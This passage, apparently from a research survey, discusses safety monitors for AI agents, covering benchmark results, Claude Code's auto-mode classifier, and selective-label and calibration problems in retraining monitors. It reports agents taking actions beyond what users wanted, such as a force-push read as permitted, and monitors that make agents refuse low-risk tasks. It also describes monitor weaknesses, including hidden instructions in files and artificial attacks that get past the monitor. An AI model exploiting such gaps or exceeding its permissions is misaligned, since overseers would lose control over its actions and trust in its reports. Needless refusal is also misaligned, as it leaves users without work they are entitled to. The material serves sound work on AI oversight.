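After training on ordinary screen changes, the model predicted the next screen slightly better but caught 13 fewer unsafe sessions. We would expect this if a model learns mainly from routine behaviour and comes to treat unfamiliar actions as harmless. It is the most direct evidence in these studies that the records used to train a monitor can make it less reliable.

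The evidence is limited to one model and one set of sessions. MobileWorld also flagged fewer safe sessions, so the training may simply have made the model more inclined to answer "safe". Any narrow training can also weaken a general model's other skills.

The safety examples raised the number of unsafe sessions caught to 81, but they also raised the number of false alarms. SeerGuard's model judged 142 sessions correctly overall, only three more than the untrained Qwen3-VL. Most of its higher recall therefore came from flagging more of both safe and unsafe sessions.

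The training was more clearly useful in a live test with 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Judging from the published scores, an agent based on Qwen3-VL completed about 43% of the high-risk tasks without a monitor, 14% with the untrained Qwen3-VL as its monitor, and 13% with SeerGuard. But the untrained monitor made the agent refuse about 29% of the low-risk tasks, compared with 17% for SeerGuard. The untrained model already recognised most of the risks, and the extra training data mainly reduced false alarms.

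AgentDoG gives a similar comparison for a smaller model. Training on the invented sessions raised the model's recall from 33% to 77% on ASSE-Safety, a benchmark from other researchers. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that really were unsafe, fell only from 87.5% to 85.5%, so the model had become better at telling safe and unsafe sessions apart. Since GPT-5.2 reached 74% recall without this training, a shortage of examples probably matters more for small models than for large ones.

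Llama Guard 3 caught only 17 of the 250 unsafe sessions in ATBench and flagged none of the 250 safe ones. *AgentDoG* suggests that this is because many guard models were trained on single messages or short chats, whereas an agent's session contains many commands and tool responses. It also reports that such models often overlook an unsafe step in the middle of a session.

DreamGuard shows how performance can change when a trained monitor moves to new data. Lin and colleagues trained it and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift, then used it unchanged on three other benchmarks. They also tested AgentDoG 1.5, a later version of AgentDoG:

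| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe caught | DreamGuard: safe flagged | AgentDoG 1.5: unsafe caught | AgentDoG 1.5: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 25.3% | 1.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 37.0% | 0.9% |

On benchmarks it wasn't trained on, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe sessions, compared with 4% on its training benchmark, and its false alarm rate was about three to eight times as high. The SafetyDrift result is also uncertain because the test may have been small. All the percentages for that benchmark are consistent with 27 unsafe and 27 safe sessions, in which case DreamGuard would have missed one unsafe session and wrongly flagged one safe one.

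The drop fits the idea that a trained monitor works best on situations like those in its records. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and the kinds of harm they contain. SafetyDrift covers risks that build up over many steps, while the other three mostly contain immediate dangers such as hidden instructions from an attacker. Lin and colleagues suggest that recalibrating the thresholds on data from the new environment might help. That requires safe sessions, which are easy to collect, but measuring how many harmful actions the monitor would then miss still requires harmful sessions.

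### Forecasts inside working agents

Zhao and colleagues examined how good a monitor's forecasts are and whether those forecasts make an agent safer. They used two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains office tasks with limits on which tools and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench contains household tasks. They ran four agents without forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, and with a gate that blocked actions whose predicted risk was too high.

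The table gives a safety score from 0 to 100 for the office tasks, and the percentage of household tasks that an agent completed with confirmed safety:

| Agent | Office: no forecast | Office: advice | Office: gate | Household: no forecast | Household: advice | Household: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
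| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The gate raised the safety score of all four agents in the office tasks, but in the household tasks it helped only Gemini. It also lowered GLM's completion score in the office tasks from 86 to 77, and GPT's from 90 to 85. On average, the models had to process about six times as much text with the gate in the office tasks, and about three times as much in the household tasks.

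Some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance. Qwen scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of office runs without forecasts, so changes of about two points mean little. In the household tasks, GPT never used the option to ask for a forecast, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 percentage points lower than without the option. The forecasts can't have caused this drop, but offering them might have. The gate's improvements of about six to ten points for Qwen, GLM and GPT in the office tasks are more convincing.

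To test the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues used recorded sessions and seven models: the four behind the agents, plus DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen-AgentWorld. Each model received a session up to some point, along with the next proposed action, and predicted whether that action or a particular later one would break a safety rule. The forecasts reached up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and up to three in the household tasks.

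Models often had fairly high overall accuracy but low recall of the risky cases. Some less accurate models caught risks more consistently than more accurate ones. For several models, recall also fell sharply after the first action, although it later recovered in some cases.

The drop over longer horizons may come from having to predict the agent's later choices as well as their effects, rather than from a poor understanding of consequences. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a public summary, and then publishes it with people's names still in it. To foresee the violation at the first step, a model has to guess that the agent will leave the names in. A monitor that checks every action gets another chance to catch the violation just before publication.

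Some of the errors also come from missing rules. The models often had better recall when given the exact rules for a task than when given general guidance or rules from other tasks. Training on recorded transitions does not always make a monitor worse at foreseeing harm. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained on state changes in agent environments, kept comparatively stable recall over longer horizons when it predicted the risk directly.

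### Replacing the forecast with the real result

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with the results of real trials. Before each decision, they ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, called a *sandbox*. If poor forecasts were the main reason for unsafe behaviour, this should have made the agents much safer.

| Agent | Safety score, forecast | Safety score, sandbox | Completion, forecast | Completion, sandbox |
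|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

The sandbox made Gemini considerably safer but did not help Qwen or GLM, so errors in predicting the immediate result were apparently not the main problem for those two agents. The sandbox shows only an action's immediate effects, and only harms that the available checks can detect. It would not reveal, for example, that a billing program needs a deleted table at the end of the month.

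In other runs, the researchers replaced the forecast's explanation with unrelated text but kept its original judgment of whether the action was risky. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that a gate can improve safety even if the agent receives no useful explanation. The result shows that the explanation contributed little to Qwen's safety, but the forecast was still useful in that the gate could use its risk judgment to block the right actions.

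They also reversed the judgments, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and approve risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini had a perfect safety score and a completion score of 4.7. An agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

One household session shows how a correct forecast can fail to prevent harm. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the monitor detected that the strip was still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate approved the action. The session failed its safety check. Because the monitor had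 predicted the danger both times, more records of such accidents might not have helped.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Most of these tests took place in simulations, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results from real work. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks users by default to approve commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic was concerned that many had stopped reading them carefully. In auto mode, a monitor makes these decisions instead of the user.

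Some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without this monitor checking them. For the rest, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives written rules, the user's messages and the agent's commands. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and tends to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it re-examines the action step by step before making the final decision. The monitor classifies actions and doesn't have to predict the next state, so it isn't a trained world model.

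The monitor does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed them so that neither the agent nor instructions hidden in a file could lead the monitor to approve something it shouldn't. In the company's tests, including them also made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without them, the monitor may lack a fact it needs, such as whether the agent found a job's name in a search or made it up.

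Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone too far. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding the second check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate, because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. A standard 95% interval for a share p of n cases, the Wilson interval, is

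[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The monitor missed 9 of 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The interval for the false alarm rate, based on 40 false alarms out of 10,000 actions, is about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic would need roughly 1,400 dangerous actions to measure the miss rate to within two percentage points.

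The interval covers only chance variation. The 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first check, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. The monitor took this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's work. These errors do not suggest that the monitor lacked knowledge of consequences, and it would not necessarily learn what this user meant from logs with more examples of destroyed work.

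Rarity can also make most of a monitor's blocks false alarms, even if its training has no gaps. Suppose one in 10,000 actions is dangerous, and the monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. In every 10,000 actions, it would block about 0.8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. The developers could catch more dangerous actions by lowering the threshold for blocking, but an even larger share of the blocks would be false alarms.

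### Comparing auto mode with human approval

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June that the company's safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A language model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

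Anthropic does not describe adjusting for users' reasons for choosing each mode, so the comparison may be confounded by differences in the work they do in each. The company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will involve more dangerous work, and auto mode will look safer than it is. The bias could also go the other way if users choose auto mode for long tasks with more opportunities for harm.

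The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it may not show which mode has less serious harm overall. Suppose the safety system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and misses no serious harm. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, even though auto mode has the lower rate among flagged sessions. The announcement doesn't report how often the system flags each kind of session.

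An experiment in the same announcement avoids both problems. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

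Because both had to judge the same commands, the choice of mode could not affect the result. But the testers worked in an environment made for the study, and people may be more careful with their own code. Auto mode still missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

Anthropic has since given the monitor more information about the situation. The monitor now checks whether code is going to a public or private location and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, wrote artificial attacks to find the monitor's weaknesses. After the changes, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The equivalent for deleting an old table would be to let the monitor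 check whether a backup exists.

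## How blocking actions removes the evidence about them

When a monitor blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done, so the log contains the proposal and the block but no outcome. A company that uses this log to test or retrain the monitor can learn only from the actions the monitor let through.

### Retraining on the actions that ran

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions of old tables, and 300 of them would do harm. The monitor blocks 250, of which 240 would have been harmful. It therefore catches 80% of the harmful deletions, and 96% of its blocks are correct. The other 750 deletions run, and 60 of them do harm. Among deletions with a recorded outcome, the rate of harm is

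60 / 750 = 8%,

although the true rate is 30%. A new monitor fitted to these records will rate deletions as much safer than they are. If it predicts 8% for every deletion and its threshold is 10%, it will let the next 1,000 through. About 300 will then do harm instead of 60.

The old monitor's accuracy in blocking harmful deletions causes this error, much as intensive care made asthma look protective in the pneumonia records. If the monitor had blocked 250 deletions at random, about 225 of the remaining 750 would have done harm, which is the correct 30%. If it had blocked every harmful deletion, the log would show no harm.

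A real predictor would use the details of each case, but this helps only partly. If the old monitor blocked every deletion for which it found no backup, the log has no outcomes for such deletions, so the new monitor must extrapolate from other cases.

The company could instead count every blocked deletion as harmful. That works well in this example, giving 310 harmful deletions out of 1,000, or 31%, but only because the old monitor was nearly always right. If a monitor blocks harmless commands, each block adds an example wrongly labeled harmful to the log, and retraining strengthens the mistake.

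Missing outcomes also make the monitor hard to test. The log shows that the monitor missed 60 harmful deletions, but not how many of its 250 blocks were correct. Its recall could be anywhere from zero, if none were correct, to 250/310, or about 81%, if all were.

Missing outcomes matter less for monitors that do not learn from their own logs, such as general language models with written rules, but their developers still need outcomes to find out whether a rule is too strict. Sometimes they can recover an outcome without running the action. For example, after a monitor blocks a command to delete a table, an engineer can check whether the table had a backup or run the command in a sandbox, though either check could miss a delayed harm.

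### Bail, loans and repeated retraining

Researchers call such data *selectively labelled*, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, discusses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Similarly, lenders don't learn whether the applicants they reject would have repaid their loans.

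*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such data estimates something narrower than its users intend. A monitor trained this way would estimate the rate of harm only among actions that an earlier monitor expected to be safe. D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the same difficulty arises in testing AI systems meant to improve on human decisions, because the test data come from those decisions.

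Repeated retraining can make the error as large as the model allows. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example in which every loan applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has the feature x = 1, and the others have x = −1. The model estimates the probability of repayment as

σ(θ × x), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Its only adjustable setting is θ, which can range from 0 to some limit B. The lender accepts applicants whose estimate is at least 50%.

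If θ starts above zero, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to B. If B is 3, the model gives the accepted group a 95% chance of repaying and the rejected group a 5% chance, although everyone in both groups would repay. If the training data had included outcomes for all applicants, training would have set θ to 0, and the lender would have accepted everyone.

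The example depends on a very crude model, in which raising the estimate for one group lowers it for the other. A more flexible model could avoid this link, but it would still have no data about the rejected group. Retraining reinforces a wrong refusal here, whereas in the deletion example it made a mostly correct monitor less strict. The direction of the error depends on how the model extrapolates from accepted cases to rejected ones.

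Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending, each with 100,000 applicants. Reusing data from earlier rounds gave almost the same results as training on only the latest accepted applicants. A doubly robust estimator did much worse and diverged, possibly because a fixed cut-off violates its assumptions. The researchers' own method, which assumes a nearly worst case for rejected applicants within set limits, came closest to the model trained on all outcomes.

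To set useful limits, the method of Valdrighi and colleagues requires a value for how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. They state that this value cannot be estimated from the accepted cases alone when the lender uses a fixed cut-off. In their main experiments they assumed it was known, and in another they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. They did not test monitors of AI agents, so it is still unknown how much retraining would distort one in practice.

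### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Some missing outcomes become available when several people make the same kind of decision and some are more lenient than others. For example, one judge may have granted bail to a defendant whom another would have jailed. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction* that uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers.

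Suppose a company sends each proposed deletion at random to one of two engineers, and each receives 1,000:

| Engineer | Approved | Harmful among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 900 | 90 |
| Strict | 750 | 60 |

To test a monitor, the company takes the 900 deletions the lenient engineer approved, all of which have recorded outcomes, and has the monitor reject the 150 it rates most dangerous. If 40 of those 150 did harm, 50 harmful deletions remain among the other 750. The strict engineer also approved 750 deletions, 60 of which did harm, so the lenient engineer and the monitor together would have done better.

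The comparison requires the two engineers to receive similar cases, which random assignment ensures on average, and the lenient engineer to approve enough deletions for the monitor to choose from. The 100 deletions that the lenient engineer refused stay blocked, so the test gives no information about how the monitor would judge them.

According to Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, researchers have used contraction to show that algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing repeat offences. They call the method heuristic and set out formal conditions for estimating the risk among all cases, including those that nobody approved. They treat the assignment of a decision-maker as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects which outcomes people observe but has no other connection with the outcomes. With two engineers,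 their formula for the overall rate of harm becomes

(difference in harmful approvals) / (difference in approvals) = (0.09 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.75) = 20%.

This can't be right for the company. Even if all 100 deletions that the lenient engineer refused were harmful, the total would be only 190 out of 1,000, or 19%. Ignoring chance variation, one of the formula's conditions must have failed.

The condition most likely to fail concerns facts that the engineers know but the log omits. No such fact can both make a deletion riskier and change the gap between the two engineers' approval rates. In practice, both engineers probably approve the clearly safe deletions and refuse the clearly dangerous ones, so they differ mainly on borderline cases. The 20% then describes only those borderline cases. Chen and colleagues regard the conditions for an exact answer as too strong.

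They also assume that every kind of case has some chance of approval. This is least plausible for the most dangerous actions, because every competent engineer refuses them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating cases that experts consistently reject as if they had turned out badly. Treating those cases this way is reasonable if the engineers refuse because they know the danger, but not if they all follow the same outdated rule.

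Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach to predict neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can leave a patient's outcome unknown. According to the paper, reweighting and other standard corrections are hard to justify when the recorded outcomes depend on the same judgments that the model is meant to support. Expert labels avoid some of the assumptions behind those corrections, but a model trained on them can reproduce the experts' mistakes.

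### Harmful predictions that come true

Decisions based on a model's prediction can also change the outcome it predicted, so using the model in a harmful way can make its predictions look better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) work out when this happens in medicine in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, and the 2025 journal version gives the same main results.

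Their setting has one yes-or-no feature X, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Once they have it, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. The proportion of patients with each value of X stays the same.

In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients because of its side effects. It predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate and treats only the patients expected to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

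Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60% survive for six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. The new policy reduces overall survival from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with worse predictions now die more often. Judged by AUROC alone, the policy would look like a success.

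Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if treatment improves survival for patients with good and poor outlooks, and doctors reserve it for those with a good outlook, the model's AUROC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone, this policy harms the patients who no longer get treatment. The result holds however accurate the model was on the old records. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, they found harmful policies that raised the AUROC, in some cases by more than 0.1.

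For a monitor, the treatment is blocking an action, and it is applied to the actions with the highest predicted risk. If no actions were blocked before the monitor was introduced, the theorem implies that a rise in AUROC means the blocks did harm and a fall means they helped, which is the opposite of the usual interpretation.

This applies to outcomes that people can observe whether or not the action runs, such as a service breaking down. In the earlier restart example, blocking restarts raises the breakdown rate of failing services from 40% to 70%. The cases the monitor rated as risky go wrong even more often, so its ranking looks better. When a monitor correctly blocks dangerous deletions, though, the sessions it rated as riskiest end without data loss, so its ranking looks worse.

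### Why good calibration can be a bad sign

A predictor is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a predictor is calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it, its use has made no difference to outcomes.

The argument is short. If the predictor gives group x the probability f(x), then calibration means

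f(x) = rate under the old policy, and f(x) = rate under the new policy.

In each group, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect, so the two rates are equal. This argument requires the two groups to receive different predictions, and they do, because otherwise the threshold would not separate them.

Suppose a monitor predicts a 60% risk of data loss in sessions where an AI proposes a deletion, and this was accurate before the monitor was deployed. If the monitor then blocks deletions and the rate of data loss in such sessions drops to 1%, it has been useful, but its original prediction is badly calibrated for the new records. The rate would stay at 60% only if the blocks achieved nothing.

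Developers should still want a monitor with accurate forecasts. A monitor can predict the risk of an action if it runs, and this forecast can remain correct even when the monitor blocks the action and prevents the harm. But the new records cannot confirm the forecast for blocked actions. Good calibration on the actions that run is still informative, and a useful monitor can have it, because the monitor did not interfere with those actions.

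Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend methods that predict outcomes under a specified treatment, and trials that give the model to a random subset of caregivers. A company could similarly give the monitor to randomly chosen teams and compare the total harm with that in the other teams. This would show whether the blocks help overall, but with rare actions it might take a very long time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorems cover only a simple case. Real monitors use many features, and engineers rarely treated every case alike before the monitor was introduced.

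### Paying for forecasts of actions that nobody takes

The same gap appears when an organisation pays experts for their forecasts. A *scoring rule* sets the payment according to the forecast and the outcome, and it is *strictly proper* if an honest forecast always has a higher expected payment than any other. One such rule charges a penalty of (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability of harm and y is 1 if harm follows and 0 otherwise. If the expert believes that the probability is r, the expected penalty is

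(f − r)² + r × (1 − r),

which is lowest when f = r.

Suppose the company blocks every action with a forecast above 5%. A blocked action has no outcome y, so the company must choose what penalty to give the expert for it. If there is no penalty, the expert does best by forecasting a high risk for every action. A fixed penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 per block works better. For an action with a 1% risk, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.0099, which is lower than the penalty for a block. For an action with a 30% risk, the best forecast that avoids a block is 5%, which has an average penalty of about 0.27, so the expert prefers the block.

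The expert will therefore put each action on the correct side of the threshold. But no payment can give the expert a strict incentive to distinguish a 30% risk from a 90% risk. Both forecasts lead to a block, so the expected payment for each doesn't depend on which risk the expert believes is correct. If one forecast pays more, it pays more under either belief.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a related problem, in which a decision-maker takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They showed that the usual symmetric scoring rules give a single expert bad incentives, and they constructed a rule that gives good ones. But they also proved that when several experts trade in a market, an expert can always benefit from exaggerating.

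Suppose a market gives plan A a 70% chance of success and plan B a 40% chance. An expert knows that the true figures are 70% and 60%. The market pays for reducing a forecast's squared error, but only for the plan that the company carries out. Correcting B to 60% earns nothing, because the company still chooses A. Raising B to 71% makes the company choose B, the worse plan, and earns the expert (0.4 − 0.6)² − (0.71 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.028 on average.

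The company can remove this incentive if every plan keeps some chance of being carried out. Suppose it picks the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and divides each payment by the probability of the plan it picked. The expected payment for a forecast is then

probability of the plan × (payment / probability of the plan) = payment,

so it no longer depends on which plan the forecast favours. The honest correction of B earns 0.04 on average, more than the exaggeration. This works for any number of actions. The converse also holds, by the argument about 30% and 90%: if some forecasts rule out an action completely, strict incentives for those forecasts are impossible.

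Dividing by the probability is the same correction as importance weighting and has the same drawback. If the less likely plan has a 5% chance of being chosen, payments for forecasts about it become 20 times as large, and so do their fluctuations. A company that trains a neural network pays no experts, but the training error takes the place of the penalty, and that error can correct forecasts only for actions that have an outcome.

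### A monitor that always blocks above its threshold

A gate with a fixed threshold runs every action below the threshold and blocks every action above it. This removes overlap, meaning different decisions in similar cases, for exactly the actions rated as dangerous. *When impact trials are not feasible* (Janse, Stel and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for medical models that alone decide who receives a treatment. Models that only advise a doctor leave more room for overlap.

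Records from before the monitor came into use can supply the missing evidence for a while, but they become outdated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients. If the technology later improves enough to help them, nobody notices, because none of them receive it.

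A company could make the same mistake after it introduces nightly backups. Suppose the backups reduce the risk that a certain deletion causes harm from 30% to 1%. A monitor that still relies on the old figure will block every such deletion, so no new outcome will contradict it, and its overestimate of the risk can last indefinitely. If a deletion that the monitor allows becomes more dangerous, harm will eventually appear in the log, so errors that make an action look too safe tend to be discovered.

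For some actions, losing this evidence is acceptable. If a false alarm takes a few minutes of an engineer's time and a miss could destroy the only copy of the customer records, a company may reasonably keep blocking the action without ever learning its exact risk.

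## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and refusing to judge

When the logs do not determine how risky an action is, a monitor can report a range of possible risks instead of a single estimate. The width of the range depends on what the developers are willing to assume. If the range does not settle whether to block the action, the monitor can still block it or pass it to a person, but both options have drawbacks.

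### Worst-case bounds

Suppose the logs cover 90% of a new agent's actions, and 3% of these do harm. The company knows nothing about the other 10%. At best none of them do harm and at worst all of them do, so the agent's overall rate of harm lies between

0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 0% = 2.7% and 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% = 12.7%.

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. The width of the range equals the share of actions that the logs don't cover, so more records of the same kind do not narrow it. An upper limit of 12.7% may help a company decide whether to deploy the agent. But for a single deletion that the logs don't cover, the range runs from 0% to 100%, which doesn't help a monitor judge that deletion.

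### Similar situations, similar risks

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that the risk of an action changes gradually from one situation to the next:

|risk in s − risk in s′| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L is the steepest slope they allow. Suppose that in the nearest situation where the logs cover deletion, 2% of deletions did harm. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.6, the risk of the proposed deletion is at most

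2% + 0.5 × 0.6 = 32%.

The lower limit is 0%, because 2% minus 30 percentage points would be negative. Another covered situation may give a tighter upper limit if it is closer, even if its risk is higher. For example, a situation 0.2 away with a risk of 10% gives an upper limit of 10% + 0.5 × 0.2 = 20%. The monitor can use the lowest upper limit that any covered situation gives. Khan and colleagues prove that even unlimited data could not produce tighter bounds on the average outcome without further assumptions.

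They tested the method on records of which news articles Yahoo showed to visitors in 2009 and whether the visitors clicked. Yahoo had picked the articles at random, so the full data gave the correct click rates to compare against. They then removed records to imitate a policy that showed the less promising half of the articles only to visitors who scored above 0.5 on one characteristic. From the remaining 10,086 records, they estimated click rates for policies with lower cut-offs. These policies left 4.3% to 16.8% of cases without coverage.

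A prediction model used alone overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski's, and they widened where the model extrapolated further. But a narrow interval can still be wrong, and the researchers report consistent agreement with the randomised data only for the larger slopes they tried.

### Why the logs cannot reveal the slope

The logs show how steeply the risk changes between the situations they cover, which gives a minimum value for L. The risk may change much more steeply elsewhere. For example, engineers might delete tables only where the risk is low and nearly constant, and stop just before the point where it jumps. The slope estimated from the logs would then be small because the engineers had avoided the steep part.

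Even the minimum slope is hard to estimate. In a second test by Khan and colleagues, on yeast data, a slope of 2 fitted nearly every sample of 4,000 records but only about 11% of samples of 10,000. The estimate also depends on the method used to fit the outcomes. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against choosing L in advance. They suggest calculating how large L could be before the decision changes, then asking whether a slope below that value is plausible.

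For a gate with a 5% threshold, the deletion in the first example passes only if

2% + L × 0.6 ≤ 5%, so L must be at most 0.05.

That is a tenth of the slope assumed before. The company also needs a distance measure that puts a test server far from a live one, because otherwise the true slope between them may be very large.

A different assumption is that risk never falls as some feature increases. Suppose deleting a table that three programs read does harm 20% of the time. If deletions never get safer as more programs read the table, deleting a table that ten programs read has at least a 20% risk of harm, even if nobody has ever done it. A monitor can then block the deletion without knowing the exact risk.

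### How strong would a hidden reason have to be?

The bounds so far assume that the recorded harm rates are right for the covered cases, but engineers' unrecorded reasons for deleting or keeping a table may have distorted them. A common form of sensitivity analysis, from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, limits the strength of these reasons with a number Γ (gamma). If two tables look identical in the log but differ in some hidden circumstance, the odds that an engineer deletes one can be at most Γ times the odds for the other. If Γ is 1, hidden circumstances have no influence on the choice.

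Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a result that has a simple form when the outcome is either harm or no harm:

odds of harm for the tables engineers kept, if somebody deleted them ≤ Γ × odds of harm for the tables they deleted.

If 3% of the recorded deletions did harm, the risk for the tables that engineers kept could be as high as this:

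| Γ | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.7 | 5% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 81 | 71% |

With a 5% threshold, a Γ of 1.7 is enough to overturn the decision to allow these deletions. Γ is probably much higher than that when engineers look for backups. In the earlier example, they deleted 90% of the tables with a backup and 10% of those without, so the odds of deletion were 9 and 1/9, and Γ was 81.

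Like L, Γ cannot be learned from the logs, but a company can ask its engineers how much their choices depended on facts that nobody recorded. The method also assumes that a deletion means the same thing in every record. If engineers copied data before deleting it and the agent does not, the limits in the table do not apply.

### Hidden reasons at one step or at every step

Weak hidden influences can add up to a large bias over several steps. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which actions have no effect on the outcome. A hidden coin flip determines whether the outcome is good and also influences the choice between two actions at every step. With Γ = 2, the decision-maker picks the first action 59% of the time if the coin came up heads and 41% if it came up tails.

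Now consider only the sessions in which the decision-maker picked the first action every time. After T steps, the odds that the outcome was good are

Γ^(T/2) to 1.

After ten steps the ratio is 32 to 1. Always taking the first action therefore appears to succeed 97% of the time, although the true rate is 50%.

The problem is manageable if hidden reasons affect only one known step, because the expected result is then a weighted average with one set of unknown weights. The task is to find the pattern of hidden influence, within the limit Γ, that would make the new policy perform worst. This search problem is *convex*, so a solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. It reduces to fitting a prediction model with overestimates penalised Γ times as heavily as underestimates.

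If several steps are affected, the unknown weights multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. A search may then stop at a pattern that is bad but not the worst, so relying on its "worst case" would give a false sense of security. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five affected steps would require new methods.

In a test of the one-step method on simulated sepsis patients, unrecorded illnesses influenced whether doctors gave antibiotics at the start, but doctors based all later decisions on recorded facts. The data were generated with Γ = 5, and the method could confirm that early antibiotics were better for values of Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies bad outcomes by Γ and divides good ones by it, could do so only up to 1.75.

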